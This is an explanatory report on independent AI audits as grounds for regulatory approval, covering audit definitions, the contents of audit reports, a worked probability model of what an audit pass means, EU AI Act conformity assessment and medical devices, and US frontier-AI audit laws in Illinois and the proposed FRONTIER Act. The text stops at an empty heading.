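# Independent AI Audits as Grounds for Regulatory Approval: Auditor Qualifications and Weaknesses in Audit Reports

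## What a third-party AI audit is

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body systematically checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports its conclusion. The practice is modelled on financial auditing, in which outside accountants check a company's books so that investors need not take the company's word for them. Governments now want similar checks for AI. New York City requires a bias audit for automated hiring tools. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the European Union's version for certain high-risk systems. Before such a system goes on sale, a notified body, which a member state has designated for the purpose, checks the maker's documents and procedures against the AI Act.

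People use the word "audit" loosely. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) applies it to checks of legal compliance, security testing, and long-running studies of how chatbots with millions of users affect society. An "audit report" that reaches an official could therefore be any of several quite different documents, some of which can support an approval much better than others.

### The parts of an audit

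*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI models. It defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The audit aims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. Assurance is the degree of confidence a reader is entitled to have in the audit's conclusion.

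Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job applications, and an employer uses the scores to choose whom to interview. A city rule limits bias by requiring an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for each sex and each racial group. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. The employer is the auditee, the body under audit, and the auditor is an outside firm. The 0.8 limit is the criterion, and last year's applications and scores are the evidence. Say the tool selected 45% of the men and 40% of the women. Dividing 40 by 45 gives 0.89, so the auditor's conclusion is that the tool meets the rule for sex. The report sets out the conclusion and the grounds for it.

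Of these parts, the criteria are the most problematic. Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for public comment on the matter, respondents disagreed over whether independent audits are even possible before such criteria exist. In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), NTIA says that an audit should at least be able to validate a company's claims about its governance controls and its system's performance and limitations.

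That makes auditing possible immediately, since the company's own claims serve as the criteria. But a company can claim very little. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer that claims only to have thought about safety before deployment. An auditor could confirm this, but the reader would learn almost nothing. The legal scholars Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, whom NTIA cites, coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak criteria to misrepresent a system.

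### Neighbouring activities

Brundage and colleagues define an *evaluation* as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. Examples include a benchmark test, which scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and the calculation of 0.89 for the hiring tool by itself. The calculation becomes an audit only when somebody sets the criterion beforehand, finds out where the data came from, reaches a conclusion and takes responsibility for it. People probably confuse the two because most audits contain evaluations.

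*Red-teaming* means attacking a system as a hostile user would, to find out how it fails. Finding a failure shows that the system can fail in that way, but finding none establishes much less, because red-teamers follow their own hunches and nobody specifies in advance what they should cover. Brundage and colleagues still want auditors to use red-teaming alongside standard procedures, because it finds failures that more structured tests miss.

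*Certification* is the issuing of a certificate, often based on an audit. The certificate records the auditor's approval but not the reasoning behind it, and that approval goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose tying each certificate to conditions such as the model version and the safety configuration, and flagging or downgrading it when one of them changes materially.

*Government inspection* is harder to distinguish from a third-party audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes. It counts the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool before it goes on the market as a third-party audit, and places third-party schemes on a scale that ends in full public inspection. In practice, though, inspectors have legal powers that private auditors lack. Inspectors also tend to come because of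 a complaint or a risk estimate, whereas a law can require every company to hire a private auditor.

*Consultancy* is advice for the client's benefit, which the client can keep private. Problems arise when one engagement serves as both consultancy and audit. Raji and colleagues cite the consulting company ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a hiring-software firm, as a case in which the client's involvement in publication led to conflicting accounts of the result.

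*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines "audit" more narrowly than Brundage and colleagues do, as a check of a system's outcomes that happens mostly after deployment and is somewhat punitive in spirit. It uses "assurance" for constructive work that also covers how the system was built and continues throughout its life. Under these definitions, much of what Brundage and colleagues call auditing, such as interviewing staff and reading board minutes, would be assurance. The disagreement is mostly about words, but a reader who moves between the two papers can misread one of them without noticing.

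### First, second and third parties

Raji and colleagues describe the conventional way to classify audits, which is by who does the checking. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product, as when the vendor's ethics team computes the impact ratios. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract checks the product or hires someone to do so, as when the employer tests the tool against the terms of purchase. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body checks the product, typically against standards someone else has already set.

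The classification applies to the engagement, so a reader can learn little about the firm from it. If the employer pays an outside firm to check the vendor's tool against the purchase contract, the audit is second-party, even though the firm itself bought nothing. If the employer pays the same firm to check the employer's use of the tool against the city rule, the audit is third-party.

Definitions of a third party differ on whether a vendor's internal audit department qualifies if it has its own head and no part in building products. Kim and colleagues define a third party as people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, includes the department. Brundage and colleagues exclude it as too dependent to provide credible assurance. Their exclusion is better for any report a regulator means to rely on, because the department and the product team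 share an employer with an interest in the audit's result.

Journalists and academics are a third case that is hard to classify. Verma and colleagues count ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS as an audit. The news organisation found racial bias in the software, which US courts use to predict reoffending. Raji and colleagues credit such outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm, but note that their work is not conventionally considered auditing. These investigators have no contract with the company, often have no access to its records, and choose their own criteria. But they are more independent of the company than an auditor it pays. Raji and colleagues add that some people would refuse to call a hired auditor "external".

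### Compliance and adequacy

In a compliance audit, the auditor establishes whether the auditee did what a rule, or its own policy, requires. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the rule or policy is good enough. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, draw this line for AI developers' written safety policies and confine themselves to compliance. (They write "review" where the policy is voluntary, since "audit" tends to imply legal duties, more formal procedures and higher assurance.)

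The two answers can be far apart for the hiring tool. Suppose 400 people applied, 100 from each of four groups, and the tool selected 40 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. The selection rate is 45% for men and 40% for women, and 45% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants. Both impact ratios are 0.89, so the employer complies. But the rate for Black women is 30%, compared with 50% for white women and for Black men, and the rule did not require anyone to calculate the resulting ratio of 0.6.

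An auditor asked only to check compliance can truthfully report a pass, but one asked to assess adequacy would have to report that the rule misses a large disparity, and might also examine whether the scores predict job performance at all. According to Raji and colleagues, critics have faulted HireVue, Twitter and Facebook for a narrow focus on fairness that drew attention away from harder matters such as privacy and whether the product is valid.

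Audits also differ in whether they assess compliance or adequacy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, provides for both. Large frontier developers would need a yearly audit of compliance with their own published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The very largest would also need an assessment of adequacy, at least every six months, from an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the government.

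A compliance auditor checks a developer's conduct against a document, while an adequacy assessor must judge whether the developer has reduced risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Two competent assessors could disagree about adequacy after seeing the same evidence, but they are much less likely to disagree about an impact ratio. A compliance finding is therefore easier to defend, but it is least useful when the audited company wrote the policy, because a company that slightly breaches a strict policy may well be safer than one that fully complies with a lax one.

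### What a complete report contains

No single official list covers everything a reader needs, but combining the proposals and bills gives nine items. The right-hand column gives the details of each for the hiring tool.

| Item | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The systems and risks under audit, with exclusions | The scoring tool, for interview selection only |
| Period | The dates that the evidence covers | Applications from January to December |
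| Criteria | The rule, standard or claim that the auditor applied | Impact ratio of at least 0.8 by sex and by race |
| Materials seen | The data, records, systems and people that the auditor examined | 400 applications with their scores |
| Methods | How the auditor tested the evidence | Fresh calculation of selection rates from the raw scores |
| Limits | What the auditor could not examine, and why | The vendor refused access to its training data |
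| Findings | The conclusion, the reasons for it, any deviations and remedies | Both ratios 0.89; the employer complies |
| Degree of confidence | How far a reader may rely on the conclusion | Moderate, because the employer supplied the data |
| Signature | The person who answers for the report | The lead auditor, with a statement of interests |

Each row is there to prevent a particular misreading. Without the period, a reader may take last year's result for this year's, and if the limits are missing, the reader may assume the auditor found no problems with the training data just because the report doesn't mention it.

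The legal texts cover these rows unevenly. The FRONTIER Act lists seven contents for its compliance audit: whether the developer substantially complied, material deviations and their rationale, an assessment of internal controls, the audit personnel, conflicts of interest, the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, and the lead auditor's signature. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, now Public Act 104-0538, lists the same seven for its yearly audit.

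Neither list includes the period, the limits or the degree of confidence. An auditor who saw only half of the relevant records could satisfy either list by describing that half accurately. Both texts include an instruction to follow generally accepted auditing practice. That might fill the gap, but the profession has not settled what that practice is for frontier AI.

The bill is stricter about adequacy, requiring the report to give the scope, period, materials and methods, and to describe any material limitation on access. The signatory certifies, among other things, that the report omits no material information. The bill does not require the report to state a degree of confidence. Brundage and colleagues include this in their proposed list, with the auditor stating one of four AI Assurance Levels. They also want the report to give the reasons for every exclusion, including denial of access,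 and enough documentation for another auditor with the same access to reproduce the key steps. They suggest a signature as a possible addition, citing evidence from financial auditing that a signing requirement improves results.

### How much of the research literature fits the definition

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) applies this sort of test to published work. It is a scoping review of system integration audits, which check how an AI system's components work together and how the system works with its surroundings or with other systems.

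In November 2024, the researchers searched six academic databases for AI terms within three words of "audit" or its variants. They found 4,182 documents and added 77 from their own collection. Software removed 1,443 duplicates and 25 retracted papers. Reviewers then screened the rest, and two votes decided whether a document received a full reading. To be included, a document had to refer to an audit, have an AI system as the audit's object, and cover how systems connect, beyond the model itself. The reviewers deliberately imposed no definition of "audit" at this stage. The final set contained 58 documents.

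They then held the 58 against three conditions that they took from aerospace, where such audits are mandatory:

- The auditors are independent and external.
- The process is systematic and traceable, and follows a standard or certification framework.
- The auditor tests evidence at the level of the fault, so that a fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system.

The literature is weak on independence. Nearly three quarters of the 58 documents take an internal approach, and 46.6% give a role to developers, who would be the auditees in an ordinary audit. Only 26 documents (44.8%) use the word "auditor", and most often they don't state the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. The literature is even weaker on standards, with fewer than 5% of the documents (two at most) referring to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents contain more than 28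 approaches to auditing and 33 different qualities to assess. 38 documents (65.5%) only conceptualise or propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits". Their reasoning follows the definitions above. Although 53.4% of the documents yield quantitative metrics, in most cases no independent party judges the numbers against a shared criterion and takes responsibility for the result.

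The conclusion seems right for this literature, though the literature may be worse than Davis and colleagues conclude. They treat the condition about system-level evidence as met because they selected for it, but they also found many documents that present the accuracy of a model alone as the performance of the whole system. The literature may also be better than they conclude, because a research paper that proposes a method has no particular need to name an auditor and, as they acknowledge, academic databases may under-represent work in industry. The figures describe what researchers wrote about one kind of audit up to late 2024, so they are not a failure rate for audits that companies now commission under a law.

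Some of the 58 documents come closer to the definition. In 2021, a team led by Christo Wilson audited the hiring platform Pymetrics as outsiders, cooperating with the company to get information and access. They limited the audit to one product because they could not get the access they needed to cover the company's other tools, and they recorded what they left out. Only 11 of the 58 documents (19.0%) have an audit summary or report among their outputs.

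## How an audit report can justify an approval

An official who approves a system on the strength of an audit moves from one statement, "the auditor found no material fault", to a quite different one, "this system may go on sale". The step is only as good as six premises that usually go unstated:

1. The criteria track the harm that the official is supposed to prevent.
2. The auditor is competent.
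3. The auditor is independent.
4. The evidence is true and sufficient.
5. The report conveys what the auditor found.
6. The official can understand the report and has the power to act on it.

### What goes wrong when a premise fails

If the criteria miss the harm, even a flawless audit can be irrelevant. For example, the official could not tell from the hiring tool's passes on sex and on race that it selected Black women at a low rate. A better auditor would only calculate the same two ratios more reliably.

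An auditor who lacks *competence* can make errors in either direction. Suppose the vendor replaced the scoring model in June. An auditor who fails to notice will average the results of two different models and may pass a bad one or fail a good one. The official probably can't detect this mistake from the report, since an auditor who missed the change has no reason to mention it.

A lack of independence produces errors in the client's favor. An auditor who wants to keep the client may omit a fault they found, or choose the more lenient of two defensible methods. A pass from such an auditor is weaker evidence than usual, but a fail may be stronger evidence, because the auditor had a reason to avoid it.

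Bad *evidence* can lead even an able, honest auditor to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the employer handed over 400 applications but left out 150 that the tool had rejected before scoring, 100 of them from women. With those included, the tool selected 80 of 300 women (27%) and 90 of 250 men (36%), so the impact ratio for sex is 0.74 and the tool breaks the rule. The omission could be accidental. Verma and colleagues use the word "auditability" for the features of a system and its surrounding processes that make an audit possible, such as traceable data and accessible logs. They report that AI developers often document their work badly, partly because many regard documentation as slow and optional.

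The *report* can lose what the auditor knew, most easily by leaving out the limits on what the auditor could examine.

A sound report is of little use if the *official* who receives it cannot follow the statistics or has no legal ground for refusing the system. The Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law warned in its comments to NTIA that audits and certifications will not create meaningful accountability without strong, enforceable consumer and civil rights protections.

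### How far a pass should move the official

Premises usually fail by degrees, so it helps to think in probabilities. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and an auditor fails 80% of the unsafe systems and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones. Then 20 unsafe systems and 855 safe ones pass. The official therefore sees 875 passing systems, of which about 2.3% are unsafe, compared with 10% of all systems before the audit.

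If the auditor instead catches only 20% of unsafe systems, 80 unsafe systems pass along with the same 855 safe ones, so about 8.6% of the systems that pass (80/935) are unsafe. The report may look exactly the same as before, but the pass should hardly change the official's estimate of the risk.

In general, if *p* is the share of systems that are unsafe, *d* the share of unsafe systems that the auditor fails, and *f* the share of safe systems that the auditor fails, then

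P(unsafe, given a pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The inputs vary across the rows of the table. In the fourth row, any maker whose system fails its first audit goes to a second auditor, whose errors are independent of the first auditor's.

| Situation | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Auditor catches 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
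| Auditor catches 20% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| Auditor catches 80%, with a second try allowed | 36 | 898 | 3.9% |
| Auditor catches 80%, but 40% of systems are unsafe | 80 | 570 | 12.3% |

The auditor in the last row is as good as in the second row, yet a system that passes is more likely to be unsafe than an unaudited system was in the original population. To work out what a pass means, an official needs to know how good the auditor is and have some idea of what kind of systems come in for audit.

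Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that approving a safe system brings a benefit of 1 and approving an unsafe one does harm of 20. Approval breaks even when the chance that the system is unsafe is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Without an audit the official should refuse, since 10% is too high. Only a pass from the stronger auditor lowers the chance enough to justify approval.

Small weaknesses in several premises also add up. Suppose the official stops an unsafe system only when all six premises hold, and each holds nine times in ten, independently. The official then stops 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the unsafe systems. If the audit still blocks 5% of the safe ones, the unsafe share of approvals is 5.2%, which is over the break-even point even though no single premise looks bad. Real failures are probably not independent (an auditor who depends on the client may also accept thin evidence),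 so the figure is only an illustration. A larger practical problem is that officials seldom know *d*, because estimating it requires finding out later which of the systems that passed were unsafe.

### What the law can do with a report

The strength that the inference needs also depends on the legal use of the report. There are at least five.

A favourable report can be a *condition of market entry*, meaning the maker may not sell the system without one. A mistaken pass then allows every copy of the product onto the market, while a mistaken fail keeps a useful product from everyone.

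An audit report can support a *presumption of compliance*, meaning authorities treat the system as lawful until someone shows otherwise. In the EU, this presumption comes from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the AI Act, explains that a maker who follows these standards is presumed to conform with the Act. An auditor who confirms that the maker followed the standard has therefore settled much of the legal question, but the approval will miss anything the standard fails to cover.

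A report can be a *condition of continued operation*, due every year or after every major change. This addresses the problem that a system can change after the auditor examines it. Illinois law requires yearly audits of frontier developers, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would too, but a duty to undergo an audit does not in itself mean that a developer loses permission to operate after a bad one.

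With *public disclosure*, the law requires the company to publish the result and leaves the decision to others. If the employer had to publish its impact ratios, no official would need to approve anything, but applicants could avoid the employer and journalists could ask questions. The premise about understanding the report then applies to applicants and journalists, who are likely to know less than a regulator.

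The last use is *protection from liability*. A law could let a company that is sued cite a favourable audit to reduce or escape damages. The injured person, who had no say in choosing the auditor, would then bear the loss from a mistaken pass. This use also gives companies the clearest reason to look for a lenient auditor. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) quotes a commenter, Farley, who thought market incentives probably favour lax audits if they have any effect at all.

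Some audit reports serve only as a supervisor's starting evidence. When an AI system is part of a very large online platform, the EU's rules on such platforms already require risk assessments and audits. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act make these the "first point of entry" for assessing the AI system. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises such systems, can still investigate.

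### Market entry under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the main example of entry by assessment. Its text, in the European Commission's *Article 43*, leaves the assessment of most high-risk systems in employment, education and law enforcement to their makers. People often assume that outside assessors have a much larger role. Verma and colleagues, for instance, write that notified bodies evaluate these systems.

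A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, with biometrics in point 1 and areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice in points 2 to 8. Annex I lists existing product laws. An AI system that is a safety component of a product under one of these laws, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if that law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

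For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the maker follows "internal control", in which no notified body takes part. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the annex, lists the steps. The maker verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design and development process is consistent with that documentation. This is a first-party audit in the terms of the previous section. The vendor of the hiring tool would assess its own tool, so the premise of independence would not hold.

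The rules are stricter for biometric systems. A maker may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied the harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. The maker must use a notified body if neither standards nor specifications exist, if it has applied the standard only in part, or if it has ignored specifications that do exist. It must also use one for any part of a standard that the EU has published with a restriction. When the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

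For products under Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, such as medical devices, the maker follows the assessment procedure in the product law, and the Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Some product laws let a maker avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the maker keeps this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

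| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | A notified body, or the maker if it fully applies the standards or specifications | 2 December 2027 | 4 years |
| Other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The maker | 2 December 2027 | No certificate |
| Products (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 | 5 years |

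#### From application to certificate

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes the procedure for assessment by a notified body. The maker applies to a body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. The declaration matters because, in the calculation above, a second try raised the unsafe share of passes from 2.3% to 3.9%. The notified body then examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It may require further evidence or tests, and if the maker's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.

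If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate with its conclusions, any conditions of validity and the data needed to identify the system. Otherwise, it must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the system fails because of its training data, the maker must retrain it before applying again.

A notified body that issues a certificate in effect grants the approval itself, and no government official checks its reasoning and premises before the system is sold. Public authorities mainly act afterwards, by supervising the market and the notified bodies. Systems in the AI Office's exclusive remit are a partial exception, for example where one company built both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its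 behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly, although the maker still pays the body directly.

#### How a certificate lapses

A certificate is valid for the period it states, up to the limits in the table. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a maker can extend it only after a re-assessment. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the maker corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the maker can appeal.

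A change to the system can also make the certificate insufficient before it expires. The maker must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or whether the system needs a new assessment, which the Act requires after any "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The notified body also audits the quality management system periodically, so the same procedure makes the audit a condition of market entry and, to some extent, of continued operation.

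#### The dates after the 2026 amendments

No maker has to go through any of this yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators cited delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. They also moved machinery out of Section A of Annex I, so AI in machines will face equivalent requirements through the machinery rules instead.

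The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if the maker significantly changes its design after the relevant date. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. For example, a vendor that lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell the tool in 2030 without ever assessing it under the Act, provided the design stays the same. Makers and users of systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

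Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same point about the delay, because the division in Annex III between outside assessment and self-assessment has not changed. The Commission can extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments. There will be little evidence on how well internal control works until makers have used it for a while, so an early extension seems unlikely.

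### AI in medical devices

Medical devices are further along, because outside reviewers already decide whether many of them may be sold. In the EU, these reviewers are called notified bodies, and they assess devices in general under one regulation (the MDR) and laboratory tests under another (the IVDR). The AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only where the product law already requires a third-party assessment, so a high-risk AI device will normally have a reviewer before the Act applies, and the Act adds to what that reviewer has to check.

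Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement from an association of medical-device notified bodies, confirms that each device will go through one integrated procedure. For example, a body reviewing software that detects tumours in scans would assess clinical safety and compliance with the AI Act's training data requirements together.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration examines a medical AI tool and itself decides whether to allow it onto the market. Raji and colleagues count this review as a third-party audit. The reviewer and the deciding official work for the same agency, so much less information can get lost between the report and the decision. In the EU, a private body reviews the device for a fee, and its certificate allows the device to be sold. The reviewer's independence and the quality of its written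 reasoning therefore matter more in the EU, because no second reviewer checks its work before the device reaches the market.

The new assessments may be late even if the bodies have experience with devices. Team-NB points out that bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act, and that countries can start designating them only after the EU and member states have adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and says the late standards will make each assessment more complex. As a group of reviewers, it has an interest in easier designation, but the legislators gave similar reasons for the delay.

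Under a transitional rule in the amendments, bodies already designated under a product law may also assess AI requirements if the authority that designated them has checked certain of the AI Act's conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. One of the recitals describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On a literal reading, it would expire about six months before the rules for devices begin to apply. The article itself sets only the application deadline, so it is not obvious what happens to a body whose application is still pending.

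Notified bodies also face pressure to work faster. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes new EU rules on their quotations, timelines and recertifications. Device makers had complained of inconsistent costs and unclear timelines, and the notified bodies replied that they may lack the resources to comply. The quotation and timeline rules will not cover contracts signed before 25 February 2027.

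How the two sets of rules fit together is still in dispute. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the device laws, but the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) notes that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would instead make the device rules the primary framework. Team-NB thinks the placement matters less than it seems because developers would have had to meet the same requirements under the device laws. If that is right, the dispute is mainly about paperwork and which authority is in charge.

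### Are mandatory audits premature?

Many companies and trade groups object that nobody has agreed what an AI audit should check. HRPA, commenting on employment, told NTIA that there are no mature, accepted standards yet for judging bias and fairness, so mandatory third-party audits might be burdensome, infringe intellectual property and even deepen mistrust of AI. TechNet called a mandate premature, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association called third-party audits an immature way to detect or mitigate bias. BSA, a software trade group, wanted the law to require internal impact assessments. Cost strengthens the objection, since the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a small firm to pay for a conclusion whose meaning is uncertain.

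Of the six premises, this objection challenges the one about criteria, and it has some force. If auditors don't know what makes a system unsafe, they may catch 20% of unsafe systems when everyone assumes 80%, and approvals will be based on passes that give almost no information about safety. The EU's experience also supports the objection. It passed its law expecting the standards to follow, and had to postpone the requirements when the standards were late.

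NTIA acknowledged the lack of standards but still recommended mandatory audits for high-risk systems, where regulators have the authority to require them. It argued that a requirement checks false claims and gives people a reason to build better evaluation methods. Protofect, a commenter, observed that companies have few incentives to commission external audits unless the law or their clients require them. If so, the criteria may not mature until audits are mandatory, because nobody has a reason to develop them before then. To limit costs, NTIA suggested a shared board for risk assessment standards, so that companies don't each pay to develop their own, and tools that let auditors ask specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data. The Certification Working Group, another commenter, considered audit costs modest compared with the overall cost of development.

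The AI Act's rule for biometrics directly contradicts the objection. It requires assessment by a notified body where no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, and lets the maker assess its own system only once there are standards to follow. This makes sense if an auditor's job is to exercise judgement, because a maker can more safely be trusted to check itself against a precise list than against a vague requirement, which it will tend to read in its own favour. But the notified body then has the least guidance for its most difficult assessments.

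Much of the disagreement goes away once the report's legal use is specified. The objection to immature audits is strong when a pass would create a presumption of compliance or a shield from liability, because both give the pass full weight. It is weaker when regulators require an audit and act on failures. In the example, even the auditor who catches only 20% of unsafe systems fails 65 systems, of which 20 (31%) are unsafe. That is three times the original rate, so an official has good reason to look more closely at those 65 while continuing to check the other 935.

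## Audit requirements for frontier AI developers in the United States

Neither Illinois nor the federal government makes the release of a frontier model depend on an audit. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits of the biggest developers from 2028. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require audits nationally. Anthropic, which such a law would cover, has circulated its own weaker draft. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

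| Instrument | Who needs an audit | Criterion | When | What the government can do after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The law's own rules, including that developers follow their frameworks | Yearly from 2028 | Sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | The developer's framework | Yearly | Sue for up to $1 million a day and seek an injunction |
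| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every six months | Order another assessment, or suspend the model if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers and their models | Listed catastrophic risks | Periodically | Ask a court to block the model if the risk is imminent |
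| White House Accord | The six companies | Probably the minimum control standards due by 31 January 2027 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Nothing specific in law, because the Accord is voluntary |

### The Illinois law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The House made no amendments, and the audit clauses in the enacted text match those of the engrossed version.

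Illinois law requires audits of any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to write a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. A company that first qualifies after that has 90 days to comply.

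From then on, the developer must hire an auditor every year. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The framework duty and the audit duty begin on the same day, so the first auditors will have little conduct under the law to examine unless they wait some months. The first reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

#### What the auditor checks

The Illinois auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10, which requires a company to follow a framework and publish a report with each new model, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor should therefore compare the company's public statements with its records. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit covers only the framework, so an auditor could complete it without looking at the company's public statements.

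Section 10 lists ten matters that the framework must address, including how the developer sets risk thresholds, secures unreleased models against theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each one, but the section does not set a required level of safety. The audit is therefore a compliance audit, even though the framework has to discuss whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

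The report must contain the seven items listed in the first section, beginning with whether the developer "substantially complied". The law does not define that phrase. An auditor could reasonably conclude that a developer substantially complied and still list a material deviation.

#### Who sees the report

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

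Both offices can request access only to the redacted report. The Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests but gave them no right to obtain one. The law also provides no procedure for challenging a redaction. The Attorney General could sue, arguing that a heavily redacted report is not the document the law requires, but would have to guess what the developer had redacted. Whistleblowers may help, because a developer may not punish safety staff who tell the Attorney General, with reasonable cause, that it has broken the law.

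#### What happens after a bad report

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the auditor finds that the developer released one model without testing it. The auditor must describe the deviation and the developer's reasons for it, and may recommend improvements. An unfavorable report carries no penalty in itself, but a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

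The untested model can stay on the market throughout, because no approval depends on the audit report. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a disclosure statement, which is the closest thing to a licence in the law. The statement gives only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer can file one regardless of its audit results.

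### The FRONTIER Act

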